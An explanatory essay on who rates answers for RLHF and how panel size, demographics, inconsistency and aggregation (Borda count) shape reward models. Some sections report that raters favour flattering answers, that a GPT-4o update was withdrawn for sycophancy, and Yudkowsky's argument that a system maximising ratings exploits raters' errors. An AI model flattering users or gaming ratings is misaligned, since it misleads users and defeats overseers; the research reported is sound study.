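Most of what is publicly known about real panels comes from two papers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's work on a forerunner of Claude. Anthropic relied on about 30 regular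 workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A larger group from Mechanical Turk mostly tried to provoke harmful answers. The demographic figures below are from Chalkidis.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 53% Southeast Asian, 17% American | All based in the US, 68% White |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or under |
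| Education | 90% with a degree | Over 70% with a degree |
| Sex | About equal numbers of men and women | About equal numbers of men and women |

OpenAI screened candidate raters by having them flag sensitive text and rank answers, then comparing their decisions with its researchers' own. According to Coyne, agreement below 75 per cent counted against a candidate. The researchers also graded candidates' answers to sensitive prompts. During the project, the researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.

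Coyne classes this as extension, and Ouyang and colleagues say that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'. Half of the panel was Southeast Asian, which suggests that it did not closely resemble the company's researchers. OpenAI relied on tests and instructions to get the judgements it wanted. These contractors' backgrounds may therefore have mattered less than critics assume, and the instructions may have mattered more, though Ouyang and colleagues say that the exact effect of different instructions needs more study.

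Even after all this, contractors agreed with each other on only 72.6 per cent of comparisons. If every comparison had been equally contested, the panel would have split about 84 to 16 on each one. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and its members agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time. So the screening did not obviously produce a more uniform panel, although the two groups may have judged different answers. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the training data seldom showed where the panel disagreed.

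Ouyang and colleagues say that the panel was "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. They add that there were other sources of bias besides the contractors. The prompts came mainly from OpenAI's early customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English.

Anthropic gave its raters more discretion. It did not screen them for agreement, chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of checking. Coyne classes this panel as evidence, but notes that Anthropic weakened its independence by discussing hard cases with the workers on Slack.

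It was also a very small crowd. Among the 30 regular workers, those from Mechanical Turk supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the comparisons in a typical week, because they took on more work and their pay rewarded speed. A panel in which a few people do most of the rating is like a smaller panel whose members contribute equally. Its effective size is

1 / (sum of each rater's share of the data, squared)

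If 15 people supply 82.5 per cent of the data and another 15 supply the rest, the panel's effective size is 21 at most. It would be smaller if the work were divided unevenly within either group.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), for which Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to attack its models. About 50 of roughly 300 workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks, so the panel's effective size was at most 77. The reported number of raters can therefore be several times the effective size of the panel.

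Other early panels had similar biases. In *LaMDA* (2022), Google reports that 116 people judged the safety of its chatbot, and acknowledges that its crowdworkers included too many people aged 25 to 34 and might not reflect its users. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI's raters had varied backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American.

### What developers disclose now

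Chalkidis found that developers have since published far less about their raters. OpenAI's later documentation does not describe who they are. Anthropic says that several outside platforms engage and manage its workers. Google says that it considered gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects for its first Gemini models, but it is unclear whether those projects included preference ratings. Meta tested candidates for Llama 2 annotation work on grammar, reading, writing and sensitive topics, but may have done so only for people who wrote sample answers. Chalkidis found nothing about how Alibaba chose raters for its Qwen models or how Google chose them for its Gemma models.

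People still cite the 40 InstructGPT contractors as if they had shaped today's assistants. They may be a poor guide to current rating, since panels could now be larger and more varied, and models do some of the work. Outsiders can't check the size or makeup of current panels because the companies don't publish those figures.

Developers also increasingly hire experts, such as lawyers, doctors and programmers, to rate answers in their fields. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip tasks that required knowledge they didn't have, but that rule becomes harder to follow once users routinely ask for help with contracts, diagnoses and large programs. The share of rating done by these experts is not public.

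Experts are the right raters for factual claims, but their expertise does not cover everything in an answer. A geriatrician can tell whether an assistant is right about the side effects of a dementia drug, but she has no special authority on whether a son should move his father into a home. If she gives one overall rating to an answer that covers both, her views on family duty enter the training data along with her medical knowledge. Coyne's proposal to split the rating into separate dimensions would let the developer use her judgement of the medicine and ask other people about family duty.

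### How many raters a panel needs

The number of raters matters most when the panel is supposed to represent a population. Suppose a developer draws raters at random and the population is evenly split on some question. In 95 per cent of such panels, the share taking either side will be within about

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

of one half, where n is the number of raters. The chance that the panel includes nobody from a group that forms 5 per cent of the population is 0.95 to the power n.

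| Raters | Margin of error | Chance that the group is absent | Expected members of the group | Margin for the group's own views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 points | 13% | 2 | Too few to estimate |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 0.6% | 5 | Too few to estimate |
| 400 | 4.9 points | Almost zero | 20 | 22 points |
| 1,500 | 2.5 points | Almost zero | 75 | 11 points |

The majority view on a small panel can easily differ from the public's. If 55 per cent of the public prefer frank answers to gentle ones, a random panel of 40 will have a majority for gentle answers about 21 per cent of the time, and will be tied another 10 per cent of the time. With 1,500 raters, the chance of the wrong majority is less than one in ten thousand. This matters because reinforcement learning can turn a narrow majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour in the model.

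The last column of the table shows that even a panel of 1,500 raters provides little information about a small group. A developer that wants to know what the group thinks has to recruit extra members of it and then give each of them less weight in the overall average.

Asking the same people for more comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half the public picks the frank answer nine times in ten and the other half picks it one time in ten. Two things then make a panel's average uncertain: which people happen to be on the panel, and which way each of them happens to choose on a given occasion. If each rater makes m comparisons, the margin is

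1.96 × √((b + w/m) / n)

where b is the variance between raters' habits (0.16 here) and w is the variance of one rater's choices around their own habit (0.09). More comparisons shrink only the part containing w. With 40 raters making one comparison each, the margin is 15.5 points. With ten each, it is 12.7, and with a thousand each it is 12.4, which is almost as low as it can go. So 40,000 comparisons from 40 people give a margin of 12.4 points, while 1,500 comparisons from 1,500 people give a margin of 2.5.

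InstructGPT used many comparisons from few people. Its reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs. That makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before excluding ties, or thousands per contractor.

Questions on which people hardly differ need fewer raters. If almost everyone who reads an answer carefully would spot the wrong drug name, b is close to zero, and a few diligent raters are enough. Under extension, the margin doesn't apply, because the raters are supposed to match the designers and the public's views are irrelevant.

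### Why contractors and volunteers are not random samples

These margins account only for random sampling error, and no developer discussed so far drew its raters at random. A contractor has to have heard of the platform, live where it recruits, read English, find the pay worthwhile and pass the screening. Each of these conditions can favour people with particular views, and hiring more people in the same way does not reduce any resulting bias.

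Education is the easiest example to quantify. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 66 per cent of the workers had a college degree, compared with 32.9 per cent of the US population. Suppose that 60 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of everyone else prefer frank answers. Then 46.6 per cent of the population would prefer them, compared with 53.2 per cent of a panel with the same share of graduates as Anthropic's. Such a panel would probably have the wrong majority, and with ten thousand raters it almost certainly would.

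The usual correction is to give each graduate a weight of about a half and each non-graduate a weight of about two. This makes the panel less precise, reducing the effective size of 324 raters to about 218 even if they all contribute equally. More seriously, it assumes that non-graduates who do online rating work think like those who don't. The two groups may differ in age, patience, income and attitude to technology, and weighting by education does not correct for these differences.

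Users who volunteer feedback are a much larger source of ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper about whose values the method passes on, argues that the diversity of OpenAI's feedback improved significantly once users in 193 countries could give it. The range of people probably did widen, but a group can include many kinds of people without including them in the right proportions. Mona, the hypothetical Egyptian woman caring for her father, may never use the product, or may use it without ever pressing the thumbs-down button. The people who press it most may be those with strong feelings or plenty of time.

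How much this matters again depends on the raters' role. Coyne argues that a developer who wants to learn the different ways an answer can hurt someone needs a diverse panel more than a proportional one, because outsiders often fail to foresee how something will harm the people it affects. A few complaints from Egypt can reveal a problem that nobody at the company had thought of, but they are poor evidence of what most Egyptians want.

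### Whether a different panel produces a different model

If the makeup of the panel matters, models trained on different groups' ratings should behave differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 people from the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific, a site that supplies participants for research. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, and some were vile. Participants rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotyping, which gave 27,375 ratings.

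People disagreed about most of the answers, and some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, which makes the gaps sound larger than they are. If half the women called an answer toxic, 18 per cent lower odds would mean that about 45 per cent of the men did. Starting from the same 50 per cent, the other two differences would give about 56 and 59 per cent.

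Ali and colleagues tested 70 demographic comparisons and found seven that were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce three or four. The evidence for the conservative effects is therefore fairly weak, but some of the other effects, including Black participants' higher ratings for sensitivity, are strong enough that they are probably not flukes. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales.

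Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of data from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and those trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. These differences are roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to no training, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

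The directions make sense because conservative and Black participants gave higher marks for emotional awareness, so their ratings probably pushed the models less towards it. But GPT-4o-mini's scores reflect only one view of emotional awareness. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might have scored lower with GPT-4o-mini and still have suited Black users better. To find out, Ali and colleagues would have needed people from each group to judge the finished models.

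The experiment is also weaker evidence about groups in general than its seven models suggest, because all seven learned from the same ratings and any quirk of the people who took part would show up in every one. The study had only 138 Black participants, who rated at most 690 answers between them, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761. Black and White participants therefore saw partly different answers, which could account for some of the difference. A useful control would be to split the White participants into two random halves, train models on each half and measure how much the models differ between halves.

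Some evidence suggests that a panel's makeup changes the resulting model, at least for small models and prompts chosen to divide people. The effects are modest, and it is unclear how much they come from the groups rather than the particular individuals in them. That uncertainty is greatest when each answer has few ratings, and answers in this study had about three on average.

### How little a rater's demographics predict

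DICES, a 2023 dataset designed to study disagreement about the safety of chatbot conversations, has far more ratings of each item. The version that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* averages 81 ratings per item, enough for researchers to estimate how much of the disagreement is associated with raters' demographics.

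In DICES, Wang and colleagues found that no single demographic trait explained more than 1.7 per cent of the variation in how people rated the same item. They also analysed two datasets on offensiveness, where the highest figures were 2.6 per cent (POPQUORN) and 6.2 per cent (D3CODE). Overall agreement was 63 to 71 per cent, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

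The main objection to choosing raters by demographics is that knowing a rater is a 60-year-old woman does little to predict how she will rate a particular answer, so it is a mistake to treat her as a spokeswoman for women of 60. Orlikowski and colleagues made this objection in 2023 and again in 2025, and Wang and colleagues cite both papers among the mixed evidence on whether demographics help to predict ratings. Ali and colleagues' data are consistent with the objection. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity among people within the same group was only between 0.33 and 0.44.

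But groups can differ noticeably even when the trait that defines them barely helps to predict individual ratings. Suppose two equally large groups rate an item, and 62.5 per cent of one and 37.5 per cent of the other call it offensive. The groups are 25 points apart and have opposite majorities, but group membership explains only about 6.2 per cent of the variation, the highest figure that Wang and colleagues found. Guessing each rater's answer from their group would be right only 62.5 per cent of the time. If group membership explained 1.7 per cent of the variation, the gap would be about 13 points.

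Wang and colleagues found the same contrast when they asked language models to predict ratings. Telling nine existing models about each rater's demographics barely changed their accuracy for individuals, which stayed at about 59 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for all of an item's raters, adding demographics reduced the mean squared error against the actual average from 0.191 to 0.132. The error fell slightly further, to 0.128, when the models also had to reason about how the demographics might matter. This is because averaging cancels out people's personal quirks but preserves differences between groups.

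These results may not carry over to other value questions. In all three datasets, raters judged whether something was unsafe or offensive, and the percentages are averages over many items. In one of the paper's examples, a Japanese rater found a post on a historically sensitive subject offensive, although most raters did not. Attitudes to caring for elderly parents may also follow religion or nationality more closely than attitudes to rude jokes do.

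The results show that quotas do less for a developer than their supporters often assume. If a trait explains 6.2 per cent of the variation, matching a panel of 40 exactly to the population on that trait reduces the margin of error only from 15.5 to 15.0 points. Quotas are more useful for correcting lopsided recruitment, such as a process that produces twice the population's share of graduates, and for making sure that small groups are present. A quota can't make two people representative of their group, because members of a group disagree too much among themselves, and only adding more raters from that group can solve this.

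Developers could also set quotas on characteristics more directly related to the subject being rated. If raters are judging advice about ageing parents, for example, whether they have nursed a parent might predict their ratings better than their age or sex, and recruiters can ask about it. A pilot study with several dozen ratings per answer would show which characteristics predict ratings before the developer pays for a full panel.

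When a panel has the authority to decide, quotas also have a justification that doesn't depend on prediction. People who have to live with the panel's decisions can reasonably object if it includes no one from their group, even if including someone would not have changed the vote.

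## What a rating does and does not reveal

A developer learns only what its raters enter on a screen, however carefully it chooses them. Suppose a user writes that he is keeping his father, who has dementia, at home because care homes are where families abandon people. He asks whether he is right. Answer A says that many homes are good and lists signs that care at home has become unsafe. Answer B praises his devotion and agrees with him. Ruth, a rater, earns a fixed sum per comparison for picking the more helpful and honest answer. She finds A more accurate but a little cold, remembers nursing her own mother, hesitates and clicks B. The new row in the dataset contains only the user's message, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

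Ruth may not have read both answers properly. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) use a rule of thumb that a person needs at least 225 milliseconds, plus 25 for every character, to read a text. Two answers of 1,800 characters each would therefore take at least about 90 seconds. In their experiment, which paid about $15 an hour, 158 of 400 recruits failed simple attention checks, and another 18 repeatedly answered too fast.

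A click that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit of information. On average it carries

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the rater picks A. This comes to a full bit if both answers are equally likely to win, but only 0.47 bits if one of them wins nine times in ten, because an observer could usually have guessed the choice. If raters also hit the wrong button one time in ten, even an evenly balanced choice gives at most 0.53 bits about what they preferred. Ranking nine answers, as some InstructGPT contractors did, carries up to 18.5 bits, since there are 362,880 possible orders. But many of the 36 pairs that it produces are redundant. If A beats B and B beats C, A's win over C adds nothing.

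Ruth's click also doesn't record her reason or how much she cared, so a reward model has to infer strength of feeling from how often raters agree. If 90 per cent of raters mildly prefer a warm tone and the other 10 per cent find it insulting, the warm answer gets a much higher score, and the score doesn't show that anyone felt insulted.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

The instructions given to raters determine what their ratings measure. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prescriptive instructions, which give raters one detailed standard to apply, from descriptive ones, which let them judge for themselves. Contractors rating answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web, received a video and detailed guidance intended to make comparisons "as unambiguous as possible". Anthropic asked its red-teaming workers to judge harmfulness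 without giving them a definition of harm.

Ruth should pick A if her instructions say never to endorse a false generalisation, but she can honestly pick B if they ask which answer she prefers. Disagreement between raters is a sign of error under the first instruction but useful information under the second, and developers do not always decide which they want. Kirk and colleagues point to an early OpenAI paper that calls judging summaries subjective and, on the same page, calls the disagreement "noise".

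Even written principles leave raters a lot of discretion. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares raters to judges, who also have to weigh general principles in particular cases. The study used two public sets of human comparisons, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o decided which one better fitted each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, the principles conflicted, with some favouring one answer and some the other. In the rest, either no principle favoured an answer or all those that did favoured the same one.

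When the principles agreed on an answer, Anthropic's raters chose the other one 28.9 per cent of the time. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14.4 per cent for overall preference. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too harsh. The 21 principles came from a separate project, so raters could go against them without ignoring any instruction. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. The percentages therefore include both careless choices and choices made for good reasons that the list leaves out.

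The results are more informative where principles conflict. Anthropic's raters tended to favour rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and seldom favoured being helpful or protecting free speech, but they did not favour any principle every time. Their choices implied an unwritten order of priority, and reward models trained on those choices learned much of it. Two such models reversed the raters' order for only 14 and 21 per cent of the pairs of principles.

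### Raters who contradict themselves

A rater who picks answer B this week might pick A if she saw the same two answers next week. Survey researchers have known about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions barely correlated with their answers to the same questions at other times. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude. In other cases, people weigh real considerations but form their answer on the spot, so the wording of the question can change it. For example, a treatment attracts more people when it is described as having a 90 per cent survival rate than when it is described as having a 10 per cent death rate.

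Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for non-attitudes and preferences made on the spot in two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which one person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classify the first case as a non-attitude. They classify the second as a preference made on the spot, because a reader can see neutrality as balanced or evasive.

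In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other about 71 per cent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7 per cent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

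These examples show that raters are sometimes inconsistent, but how often is much less certain. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar pairs they rated. But only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs the paper lists as inconsistent contained identical answers. In the others, the answers differed, so the rater could reasonably score them differently.

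To find out what inconsistent raters do to a dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each rater. Nobody in PluriHarms had rated the same prompt twice, so they sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for random prompts scored by the same rater

A value near 1 means that knowing the theme does not help predict the rater's scores. On average, raters below the median on this measure scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful than raters above it did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

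The measure can penalise raters for distinguishing between prompts on the same theme. Suppose Ann gives every prompt about self-injury a 90 because the subject alarms her. Ben gives 90 to a request for methods and 10 to a parent's question about which household objects to lock away. Ann's inconsistency on this theme is 0, while Ben's could be 1 or more. The filter would keep Ann and might remove Ben, although neither has contradicted themselves. If many raters are like Ann and Ben, that would explain why the "consistent" ones see more harm.

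The 18.6 per cent is also hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Those 28 changes would be 18.7 per cent of 150 prompts, so the reported figure may combine the two. If it does, removing inconsistent raters changed about 11 per cent of verdicts. Removing a random half of the panel would probably change some verdicts too, and testing this would show how many.

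Filtering out inconsistent raters probably removes real opinions as well as noise, and the raters it removes tend to be more permissive. A developer could easily miss the change, because raters' demographics and politics barely predicted their inconsistency. The panel could keep the same mix of ages, sexes and parties and still become stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

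Repeating identical items is a fairer test, but 20 repeats are too few to distinguish a mild preference from random choice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, at least 20 items after the first showing, until each rater has done 15 to 20 repeats. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 job. A rater with a mild preference for frankness, who picks the frank answer three times in four, will make the same choice on a repeat 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50 per cent for someone tossing a coin. Over 20 repeats, the expected difference is only two or three matches.

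Repeated ratings are therefore more useful for deciding which items to drop than which people to drop. If hardly any raters score replies to "Hello" consistently, the developer can leave greetings out of the preference data. Repeats also can't identify a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative, because that rater's scores will be consistent.

### Flattery

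Consistency checks cannot remove a habit that most raters share, such as favouring answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested for this habit in Anthropic's helpfulness data. It described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

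Agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated justified from unjustified agreement in three datasets: Anthropic's, Chatbot Arena (votes by members of the public on competing models) and Community Alignment (ratings from five countries). A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the chosen answer agreed with the user more or less than the rejected one did.

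| Dataset | More | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. Much of this preference was harmless. In Anthropic's data, the gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. But for the same kind of invalid claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These figures are rough, since some categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons.

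Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. This conclusion is reasonable for Anthropic's paid raters and for Community Alignment, but much less so for the public votes in Chatbot Arena. They add that even a dataset in which users are mostly right could teach a model the cruder lesson that agreeing with users is rewarded.

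OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o also suggests that users' ratings encourage flattery. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The case shows that the problem can reach a widely used product, but it is weak evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

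AI feedback can produce flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against an AI judge whose scoring rules emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rules that played those values down. They chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows only that AI feedback can cause it.

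### "Delve" and other favoured words

Raters' taste in words may also affect how models write. Juzek and Ward had a base version and a post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The base version used "underscore" as a verb 4.3 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 124.9 times.

Post-training includes more than preference training, so Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. They had Llama write many abstracts from the same notes and chose 30 pairs of similar length, in which one abstract had far more of the favoured words. In 4,039 ratings, people chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4 per cent of the time. The margin of error is about 1.5 points, or somewhat more because each person rated up to 20 pairs. The preference is probably real but tiny.

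Reinforcement learning can magnify a small preference. At the mathematical optimum, with β at 0.1, a 52.4 per cent win rate would make the favoured abstract about 2.6 times as likely as the other. That is much smaller than the 29-fold rise in "underscore", so either real training amplifies such preferences more strongly or another part of post-training contributes.

Juzek and Ward did not test journalists' speculation that models use "delve" because companies hire raters in African countries where the word is more common in formal English. They excluded abstracts containing any of 21 notorious "AI words" because of the backlash against "delve". About 90 per cent of their recruits came from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, so the experiment cannot show whether British or American raters would have the same taste.

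### Why more ratings can make an error worse

More ratings from the same people reduce random error but not the errors those people share. For example, if hurried raters favour gentle answers because they are more pleasant to read, extra ratings only train the reward model to match that preference more closely.

The online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes and debates Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that errors in human ratings could lead to catastrophe. He says raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best way to predict their ratings is to predict the errors too. A system that maximises ratings will then favour the cases that raters get wrong.

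One participant in the dialogue doubts that this would be deadly, since a slightly wrong reward model should lose only a little value. The other replies that small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere, but that in many situations people's ratings are very far from what they want. Even everyday judgements can be quite inaccurate. For example, queues might take up 95 per cent of a day at a theme park but only about 30 per cent of a visitor's memory of it.

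A system could learn the concept of happiness perfectly well and still pursue high ratings, because its training rewarded high ratings. This is the reply to the doubter's suggestion that a trillion varied examples of happy situations might specify every aspect of happiness that matters.

The flattery findings support the claim that some errors are systematic. Whether such errors lead to catastrophe depends on how large they become in situations unlike any that raters have seen, which can't be determined from ratings of ordinary conversations. A developer who knows about a systematic error can correct for it. For example, raters may use length as a shortcut for quality, so OpenAI asked its summarisation raters how good a summary was, given its length. But noticing the error in the first place takes evidence from outside the ratings, such as what the same people choose after an hour's thought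 or how the advice worked out for the user.

### Asking for more than a click

A graded scale lets raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, as Meta's did for Llama 2. In principle, a scale from 0 to 100 can carry 6.7 bits. But if a rater's scores vary by 15 points in either direction, the scale has only three or four distinguishable levels, which is less than two bits. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite research from 1971 in which people chose one option in a direct comparison but gave the other a higher score, so a scale can't be treated as a more detailed measure of the same preference. They recommend adding an "unsure" button and asking separately about qualities such as accuracy and clarity.

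Raters for PKU-SafeRLHF separately recorded which answer was more helpful, which was safer and which they preferred overall. Buyl and colleagues worked out the order of priority among the 21 principles for each kind of choice. The order for overall preference differed from the order for helpfulness on 26 per cent of pairs of principles, and from the order for safety on 32 per cent. The gap between those two figures is within the margin of error, but both are large enough to show that recording only an overall preference loses a lot of information about how raters judge helpfulness and safety.

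Written reasons could reveal still more. Kirk and colleagues list explanations and rewritten answers among the kinds of feedback researchers have already collected. Ruth might write that A is right but cold, or rewrite A in a warmer tone, which would serve the user better than either original. But writing takes much longer than clicking, and people do not always know why they chose an answer, so Ruth might never mention her mother. A developer could ask for reasons on a small sample of comparisons, which would be enough to find out whether raters understand the instructions as intended.

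*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes adding brain recordings to the usual training data, a method it calls "reinforcement learning from human brain". Donoso, who works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, argues that a rating is only a small part of what happens in a person's brain, so recordings might capture parts of a judgement that the rating leaves out. Researchers have already reconstructed text from imagined speech. But Donoso presents the benefit for language models as a hypothesis and describes such training as largely unexplored for high-level mental functions.

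A developer who used brain signals would still need ratings, because the only way to learn which signals mean approval is to match them with what people say or do. More precise measurement could also make flattery worse. Ruth enjoyed reading B although she thought A was more accurate, so a recording of her pleasure would favour B. Heart rate and skin conductance are much easier to measure but have the same drawback. These signals may be more useful for people who cannot give ratings, such as the father of Mona, the hypothetical Egyptian carer. He stiffens when a stranger washes him.

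## Combining ratings that disagree

A model can be unrepresentative even if its developer recruits 100 raters who match the target population exactly and make every choice carefully and sincerely. This is because training has to turn their differing opinions into one score for each answer.

Take a user who asks whether to move his father, who has dementia, into a care home. Sixty raters slightly prefer answer A, and forty strongly prefer answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores only to the share of raters who choose each answer, so the fitted gap is

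r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The gap would be the same however strongly each group cared. If each of the sixty would be one point more satisfied with A, on a scale from 0 to 10, and each of the forty would be six points more satisfied with B, then the panel would be 1.8 points more satisfied on average with B, but A would still get the higher score.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, is 0.1, training on a panel that favoured answer A by 60 to 40 can produce a model that gives A 98 per cent of the time.

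### How the majority's favourite can lose

With three or more answers, the fitted scores can also contradict a majority's preference. Suppose answer A recommends care at home, while B and C both recommend a care home, but C is less clearly written than B. Fifty-five raters rank them A, B, C, and forty-five rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins and the scores that best fit those results. A's score is set to 0 because only the differences between scores matter.

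| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% | −0.99 |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but B gets the highest score. No single scale can reproduce both B's narrow loss to A and its unanimous win over C, so the best fit is a compromise. It predicts that 63 per cent of raters would choose B over A, when only 45 per cent do. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1, training on these scores would make B about 200 times as likely as A.

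The scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count, after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45. Dividing each total by the maximum of 200 gives the average win rates in the table.

At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. If the two differed, raising or lowering the answer's score would reduce the training penalty. A higher score also means a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their average win rates.

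Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that an RLHF reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper on chess tournaments. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the Borda count only approximates what a reward model does.

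Putting B first is defensible because no rater ranks B last, while forty-five rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and its critics object that this rewards bland answers over ones that some people love and others dislike.

C's influence on the result is harder to defend. If the developer had collected ratings of only A and B, A would have scored 0.20 higher than B. Adding C puts B ahead, even though C is nobody's first choice.

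Voting theorists call B and C clones, because every rater ranks them next to each other. Clones are likely in preference data, since a language model asked for several answers often writes the same one in different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives an answer less weight the more near-duplicates it has. The fix assumes that raters split almost evenly between near-duplicates, so it would not cover this example, in which everyone prefers B to C. Somebody also has to decide how to measure the similarity of two answers.

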